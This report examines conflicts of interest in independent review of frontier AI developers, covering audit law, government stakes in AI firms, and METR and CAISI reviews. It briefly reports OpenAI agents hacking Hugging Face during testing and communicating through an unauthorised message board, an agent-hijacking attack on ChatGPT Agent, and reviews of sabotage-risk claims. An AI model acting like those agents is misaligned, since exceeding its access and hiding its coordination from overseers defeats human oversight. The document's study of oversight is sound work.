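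*Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) concerned a less direct interest. Alabama's optometry board consisted entirely of optometrists in private practice. Their professional association accused optometrists employed by the company Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct and asked the board to revoke their licences. About half the state's optometrists worked for companies, so the board's members could expect more patients if they ruled against them. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a lower court could disqualify the board for this reason, without proof that any member was actually biased. It sent the case back only because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile decided that optometrists could work for companies.

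Six years later, in *Friedman v. Rogers*, the U.S. Supreme Court let Texas reserve a majority of its optometry board for members of one professional group. An optometrist had a right to an impartial hearing if the board tried to discipline him, but he couldn't object to the board's membership in general. Due process is stricter about who decides a case than about who writes a rule. It also protects the accused from a hostile judge, while the usual worry about AI reviewers is that they will be too friendly. A member of the public who suspects a reviewer went easy on a developer can't rely on *Tumey*.

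Federal officials come under a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It forbids employees of the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, if they know that they have a financial interest in it. The statute also counts the interests of:

- the employee's spouse, minor children and general partners;
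- any organisation that the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom the employee is negotiating for a job or has already arranged one.

A regulation exempts small holdings, generally up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies that are parties to the matter. A CAISI scientist with $10,000 of shares in Google's parent company could help test a Google model. A colleague with $20,000 would have to sell, stay out of the test or get a waiver. The exemption does not cover shares in a company that is still private, however few the employee owns.

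Under the SEC's independence rule for auditors of public companies, Rule 2-01, an audit firm loses its independence if the firm, a member of the audit team or that person's immediate family owns even one share in the client. The rule also bars fees that depend on a result and requires lead partners to hand over to a colleague after five years. An auditor fails the rule's general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it could not judge objectively. The client still hires and pays the auditor, however, and Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron did not disqualify it from auditing the company.

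### The boiler letter

Unpaid reviewers can still have financial stakes. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) began with a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The Society (ASME) publishes a boiler code that many American states and cities have made law. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) explains that, to prevent fires and explosions, the code required the fuel to cut off automatically when the water fell below the lowest visible part of the gauge glass.

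McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, developed a version with a time delay. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the volunteer subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurance company. In 1971 the two men met with McDonnell & Miller's executives in Chicago and helped prepare a letter asking ASME about delayed cutoffs. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court during oral argument that a sales executive signed the letter.

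An ASME employee who handled thousands of such inquiries passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the answer without consulting the whole subcommittee. The answer stated that a cutoff must operate immediately. It did not call Hydrolevel's device dangerous, but McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that the device violated the code.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable for the antitrust violation, even though the society had not approved the scheme or profited from it. Its volunteers had used the authority ASME gave them, and customers had reason to trust a letter from ASME. The Court thought liability would encourage standards bodies to stop their volunteers from abusing their positions.

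The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same problem if it borrows staff from developers. Suppose an employee on loan from one developer answers a letter about whether a competitor's safeguards meet the standard. The employee might receive nothing for the answer, but the employer could gain customers from it. A rule limited to the reviewer's own pay and shares would not cover this stake.

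### What happens when the reviewed company pays

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where many polluting factories must have a private environmental audit every year. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system, and the other got a new one with four changes:

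1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so better recruitment can't explain the result. Factories under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

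The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from removing the auditors' stake and how much from checking their work. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. A second evaluator could repeat a test of a model's biological knowledge, but would find it harder to check an auditor's judgement that a company's safety team has enough influence.

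Credit rating agencies seem to have become more generous when the companies whose bonds they rated began paying them. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and they used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had more to gain from a generous rating or more room to raise it.

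The issuer-pays system had far worse results before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency often adjusted its model's results to give its top AAA rating to a larger slice than the model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA slices met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. The study doesn't prove that fees caused this, since analysts may have believed that house prices would keep rising. But the adjustments favoured the paying customers, and the products with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

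Factory inspections show a similar pattern. Western brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid overtime. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before, or had less training or experience, so who paid was only one influence. The study was observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

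The evidence is mixed. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, found that among American companies in financial trouble, auditors who earned more from a client were no less willing to warn that it might fail. The researchers suggest that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing one client. The auditors that AI developers hire under the White House Accord have less to fear, because their reports go to a board committee and the public may never learn that they missed something.

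### Evaluators, donors and former staff

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has received free model access and computing credits from them. Whether this is a financial stake depends partly on whether a developer can withdraw its support after a critical report. If it can, METR has something valuable to lose, whereas a promise of two years' access whatever METR finds would remove that risk for those two years. It also depends on how the credits can be used. Credits that work only for the agreed tests just give an evaluator the means to run them, but credits it can spend on its other research are closer to a fee.

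An industry-wide levy, such as the charge on computing power in Mark Thomas's plan, mostly passes the test. The levy gives the reviewer an interest in the industry's growth. That interest has little effect on a decision about one company's test results, but it could matter if the reviewer had to decide whether every developer should stop training for six months. Congress could reduce this stake by fixing the reviewer's budget in advance and adjusting the levy rate to match. The reviewer also shouldn't keep the fines it imposes, because that would give it the mayor's motive to convict.

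A reviewer can also have an indirect financial stake through its donors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose 2026 index gave Anthropic one of its three best grades. Outside experts awarded those grades, and there is no evidence that Tallinn influenced them. But a reviewer that relies on one donor may worry about criticising a company in which that donor has a fortune invested. The worry is smaller if the donor supplies only 5% of the budget or has already made an irrevocable gift.

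Even a completed gift can leave a sense of obligation. A coal executive spent $3 million supporting a candidate for West Virginia's highest court while his company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict there. The candidate won and voted for the company in the appeal. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the new justice should have stepped aside, because "the probability of actual bias" was too high.

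Staff who leave a developer often keep shares in it. Someone with $2 million of a former employer's shares has a large stake in that company's reviews and a smaller one in its competitors' reviews. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. Selling the shares solves the problem, but employees of private companies may be able to sell only when the company allows it. Until the shares are sold, the reviewer could work on other matters.

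Developers also test one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. Each had the expertise to find faults and something to gain from finding them, but each also had a reason to be gentle, because its competitor was writing a report about it. The gentle peer reviews among the largest accounting firms suggest that the second motive can outweigh the first. Developers can learn a lot from testing each other's models, but a competitor can't provide independent review.

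### A government with money in the industry

A public agency seems a natural choice of neutral reviewer, because its staff draw salaries and it has no shareholders. In the United States, that neutrality has become less certain since 2025 because the government has taken stakes in private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank. Many of the companies produce minerals or computer chips. No deal for shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI had emerged by early December 2026, but the government had obtained or considered several financial interests in the wider AI industry.

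| Company | What the government has obtained or considered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, under an August 2025 agreement worth $8.9 billion | Government holds the stake |
| GlobalFoundries | About 2% of the shares | Company announced the agreement in 2026 |
| Nvidia | 25% charge on H200 chips bound for China | Nvidia has stopped these shipments |
| Nvidia | Shares | President Trump has considered it |
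| OpenAI | 5% of the shares | Talks reported, but no deal |
| Anthropic | Shares | Trump has said "I might" |

The U.S. government's Intel stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026, four times its cost, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Intel describes the holding as passive. The government has no board seat and, with limited exceptions, votes as the board recommends. Those terms limit its control over Intel, but the government can still use its other powers to raise the share price.

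Nvidia is a closer case, because it signed the White House Accord and its chips train most frontier models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The government collects the money as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200. A 25% charge on all of those sales would have brought in $600 million. The Commerce Department decides whether to license the exports, so its security decisions also affect government revenue.

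OpenAI volunteered a 5% stake, which would have been worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Sam Altman wanted other American developers to put the same share into a public fund. Equal stakes would give the government less reason to favour one developer over another, but more reason to want the whole industry to grow. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the plan would probably need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake, through a one-time 50% tax payable in shares, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026).

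A government can review AI companies' models while considering investing in the companies. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government cybersecurity tests. Two days later, NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed taking shares in AI companies, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. Anthropic was not part of those discussions. In a later interview with TIME, Trump said "I might" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

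The Ohio cases help identify who has the conflict. A CAISI scientist is much like the mayor in *Dugan*, because the scientist's salary doesn't depend on Intel's share price. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel and GlobalFoundries deals. A commerce secretary who is responsible for those investments and can overrule CAISI is more like Mayor Pugh.

A $43 billion stake is less than 1% of what the federal government takes in each year, while fines supplied about half of the village's revenue in *Ward*. The political temptation may be greater than the financial one. Trump said he "should be a stockbroker" when he talked about the Intel deal, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A president who presents an investment as a personal success won't welcome a safety report that halves its value. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute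 told CBS News that a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" creates many problems.

Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. Section 208 does not apply to presidents, so he can take part in decisions about Nvidia that an ordinary official with the same shares would have to avoid.

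Governments also buy AI. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer doesn't profit from passing an unsafe product, but it may resist a finding that takes away a tool it relies on. The government's later treatment of Anthropic suggests a different kind of interest. Axios (2026) reported that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. The government had no shares to protect, so catching any bias against the company would have required published reasons and a right of appeal, not a rule about financial stakes.

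### Keeping the experts

Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would rule out many of the best-informed reviewers, and those who remained might be honest but miss important faults.

Drug regulation gives some idea of what would happen if reviewers with a financial stake were excluded. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Without the votes of people with conflicts, the margins would usually have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority would have been the same. A panel can apparently manage without these votes, though the people who cast them may also have influenced colleagues during the discussion.

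In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared how experts with different financial ties voted. Experts with ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the usual odds. Experts with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An AI scientist who has advised four developers may therefore be a safer reviewer than one who has advised only the company under review.

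Excluding experts with a financial stake works best when it bars them only from the decision. A former OpenAI engineer with shares could explain how the company trains its models, suggest tests and answer questions, while people without shares decide whether the model passes. If the engineer sold the shares, they could help decide too. Federal employees who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax on their gains, and Congress could extend that treatment to private reviewers.

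Disclosing a financial stake is easier than excluding everyone who has one, but it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more if the other person guessed too high, and about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive. Perhaps they felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the effect may be weaker among professionals who care about their reputations. Disclosure is still useful to an agency that can replace the reviewer, but a member of the public can only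 guess how much to discount the report.

Random assignment removes a reviewer's reason to please a company in the hope of being rehired. Gujarat adopted the idea for its environmental audits in 2015. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex financial products. The final law instead told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice. Random assignment doesn't address conflicts from shares or job offers, so somebody must exclude reviewers with those conflicts before the draw.

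Pooled funding stops a developer from cutting off the money after a bad report. But reviewers with secure funding may do as little as possible unless someone checks their work. Gujarat's auditors had a guaranteed fee, but they knew that another engineer might repeat their measurements. An AI scheme would similarly need a second team to redo a sample of the tests, and its organisers would need to drop reviewers who repeatedly missed serious problems.

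The White House Accord's six company signatories could adopt much of this without a new law. They could pay their audit budgets into a common fund and let an outside body draw each company's auditor from a qualified list. The difficulty would be finding enough auditors for the list. If only four organisations can assess a frontier developer, and three of them have staff who own shares in it or consult for it, only one is eligible.

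## Independent review of AI developers in law and in practice

Under the White House Accord, each developer picks its own outside auditor, but legislators have begun to put conditions on that choice. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other AI law in the United States requires a third-party audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Meanwhile, the nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its experience is the best evidence of what an independent reviewer can do without legal power.

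### The laws and bills so far

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law on 6 July 2026. It requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Legislators moved the date for the audits from 2027 to 2028. According to The X Radio, they also clarified what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information after Anthropic, Republican senators and others raised concerns.

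Other states require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that this requirement does not oblige developers to have an audit.

California enacted two more laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they can sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that can show the state they have expertise in AI risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry couldn't be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires any company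 to hire an auditor.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in Congress on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the same day. Congress has not passed it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two tiers of review, both limited to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need an annual compliance audit. One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

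Anthropic has written a competing bill. Politico reported in October that the company had been showing it to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both federal bills would override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 among the laws the FRONTIER Act targets, so Congress could replace the first American audit requirement before any audit takes place under it.

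The European Union already has a system in operation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act.

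Australia's plan is the least developed. Until the government publishes a bill, nobody can say who would choose the evaluators or what they would see.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Anthropic's draft | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill, not passed | Private draft | In operation for signatories |
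| Who may review | Competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | Organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | Qualified independent evaluator |
| Who chooses the reviewer | Developer | Developer | Not reported, but the developer may pay | Developer |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months | Periodically | Usually before a new model's release |
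| Who can stop a model | Nobody under this law | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

None of these laws or bills adopts the central fund and random assignment that made Gujarat's environmental auditors more honest. The American measures mostly let the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor can still hope to be rehired.

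Illinois also bars an audit if either party has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the statute doesn't define. A developer therefore couldn't hire an auditing start-up that it partly owned. The developer's competitor apparently could, even though a rival would then own part of its auditor. The rule is also weak on shares that individual auditors own. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it, but the law doesn't clearly require those staff to step aside.

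California's AB 1405 deals better with both cases. An auditor must turn down work if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) quotes the law. It can't audit systems it helped design, and it can't assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company during the previous 12 months. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but legislators dropped that, so auditors can start job talks as soon as the audit ends.

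The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing. A verification organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the fault and recommended a proper remedy. That risk would give the organisation a reason to be thorough, which neutrality alone does not provide.

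The bill shields licensed organisations from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they assessed, unless the victim proves wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small evaluator, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

The timetable also has a gap. The duty to hire a verification organisation begins a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, so it never begins if officials license none. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on how many of these organisations exist and how independent they are, which would at least expose the problem.

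### What reviewers see and whom they tell

In Illinois, a developer must give its auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The FRONTIER Act adds access to staff and systems. For example, if a developer has recorded that a model passed a test for biological danger, a reviewer with this added access can question the engineer and repeat the test to learn whether the result is reliable, instead of having to take much of the record on trust.

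The government may not learn everything the auditor finds. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to the unredacted report. However, the law exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

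California's register is weaker on this point because the auditor owes its report to the company that hired it. Verification organisations must report their methods and funding to the state every year, but GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows no duty to pass on what they find. A company sued over harm from AI may choose to reveal a good audit, which is relevant but not conclusive evidence under SB 813.

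Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. Officials could also read the unredacted report and the supporting material on request. The organisation would have to tell both the department and the developer within seven days of concluding that a new discovery had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

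Under the EU code, developers send the Commission's AI Office a report on their model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The code has two large exceptions to external evaluation. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it means that this shortage excuses companies from external evaluation.

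### After a bad report

Most Illinois audits will check whether the developer did what the law requires, which includes following its own safety framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its framework for up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. Nobody can use this law to order changes to a lax framework or to halt a release.

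The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reviewer would therefore have to estimate the good a model will do as well as the harm, and a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

Suppose a verification organisation finds that a developer's protections against biological misuse are too weak, although no attack seems imminent, and recommends a fix. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must report the exchange to the Commerce Department. If it refuses the fix and honestly reports the refusal, it appears to have met its reporting duties. The bill tells the department to write regulations on when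 corrective action is mandatory. These could close the gap, but the strength of the system would depend on what they require.

Stronger powers apply if the danger is imminent. The verification organisation must then alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer can demand a quick hearing and go to court. But the secretary does not have to act on the warning, and may also act against the advice of the department's AI security chief.

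Anthropic's draft would let a judge decide whether to suspend a model. Evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would be the only agency that could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

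Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspension difficult. In June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the episode also supports its argument. A judge would expect evidence, and a president who disliked a company couldn't dismiss the judge. Because a court hearing takes time, Congress could combine the two plans by letting the secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

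### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR reviews some of them. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR considered this arrangement closer to rigorous scrutiny than earlier ones, but said that its own practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

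In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR published reviews of two successive versions of the report and explained the differences between them.

METR's May review was much more critical. Anthropic's February risk report had discussed the danger that AI would take over AI research, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

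The February report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR didn't check whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Readers therefore learned that METR found the argument weak, but they still couldn't judge the private evidence themselves.

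After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, METR also investigated how they had behaved and worked together. According to Inc. Russia, METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board they had built inside the company's systems.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's most important review so far concerns AI speeding up AI research, which was also the subject of the May dispute. With this acceleration, dangerous capabilities may arrive before a developer has prepared safeguards for them, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. The company crosses the threshold if it observes a large enough speed-up or expects one.

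Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and on 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at tasks with clearly defined goals about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speed-up.

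Outsiders can't check how METR reached that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a rival could use a detailed account of how a leading developer speeds up its research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the public can't tell which purpose a particular one served. METR could at least say how much was missing and how important it was.

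In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR found the problem because it could compare the report's conclusion with Anthropic's data. An auditor confirming only that Anthropic had published the report on time would have missed it.

Five days after the assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid in the filing, since investors can sue a company that misleads them about its shares.

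These reviews show that a reviewer without legal authority can be independent enough to contradict a company in public more than once. But METR could not make Anthropic publish the evidence, correct the August report or slow its research. Anthropic decided whether to invite a review, what to share and what to do with the findings.

Anthropic also cooperated willingly, which limits what the evidence shows about the rest of the industry. A developer with more to hide could decline a review, and METR would have nothing to publish. The redactions would also differ under each of the laws above. If an Illinois auditor had produced the November assessment, state officials would have been entitled only to a redacted copy, while under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department could have demanded the full version.

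### Evaluators inside the company

Most reviewers see a developer's work after the company has written it up. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or permanently, with roughly the same access as an employee. They could notice that a team had skipped a test, or that a model had behaved strangely during training, before anyone prepared a report. Dario Amodei promised this kind of access in September 2026.

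On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study whether verification organisations could station staff at frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The officials were also to study a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and to make recommendations by 16 November. The order brought forward preparations for California's two new laws to 2027.

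Nuclear regulation offers a working example of independent review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant in the United States. It limits how many years they can stay at one site, because inspectors who work alongside plant staff for long enough begin to share their point of view. The inspectors report to the Commission, which can shut the reactor down.

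Working close to a company can make an examiner's job harder, even when the examiner works for a powerful institution. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed Carmen Segarra at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her seven months after hiring her. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. Recordings she had secretly made, broadcast in 2014, showed colleagues reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied dismissing her because of her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

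An AI evaluator embedded at a developer's invitation has less protection than Segarra had, because the developer can withdraw the invitation. A contract could reduce this risk by fixing the length of the placement in advance, letting the evaluator's organisation choose who goes, and requiring the developer to give public reasons for ending it early. The evaluator would also need permission to report outside the company, because otherwise the person who knows most about a problem might be unable to disclose it.

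### CAISI's tests and their limits

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing office, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the office CAISI in 2025. Government scientists can bring knowledge that private evaluators lack, especially classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers.

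In 2025, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws because they endangered its customers and could be repaired quickly. Cooperation is harder to rely on when a finding would delay a valuable product for months. CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model or to wait for the results before releasing it. The Commerce Department used a different power to impose export controls on Anthropic in June 2026.

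CAISI also has limited capacity. It competes for staff with laboratories that pay far more, and it must choose between testing many models briefly and testing a few in depth. The FRONTIER Act would ease the problem by leaving most assessments to licensed organisations that developers pay. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules and could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether another team gets the same result.

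### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can describe a two-week test by a small team or a permanent investigation with access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between types of audit. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, fairly close to what evaluators already do. Each higher level requires deeper access and less trust in what the company says. At Level 4, auditors would verify a developer's claims continuously and well enough to catch deliberate deception, so that governments could rely on the results in an international treaty.

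They recommend Level 1 as a general baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR admitted that a dishonest company could game a review like its 2025 pilot, which puts the pilot well short of Level 4. Labelling each review with its level would help the public, because otherwise a company that has had a brief test and a company that has opened its records for a year can both announce that they passed an independent audit.

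Even a Level 4 audit doesn't make a weak safety framework stricter. An earlier version of California's SB 813 addressed that problem. According to the California State Assembly, the bill would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The final law dropped both standards.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways to review whether a company follows its own safety framework. These options differ in who does the review, what the reviewer can see, how much the public learns and how the findings affect decisions about a model. According to the paper, developers hesitate because reviewers can leak secrets, reviews cost money, and a bad result damages a company's reputation. Secure reading rooms and staff vetting help prevent leaks,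 but the reputational risk can't be removed without losing much of the review's value.

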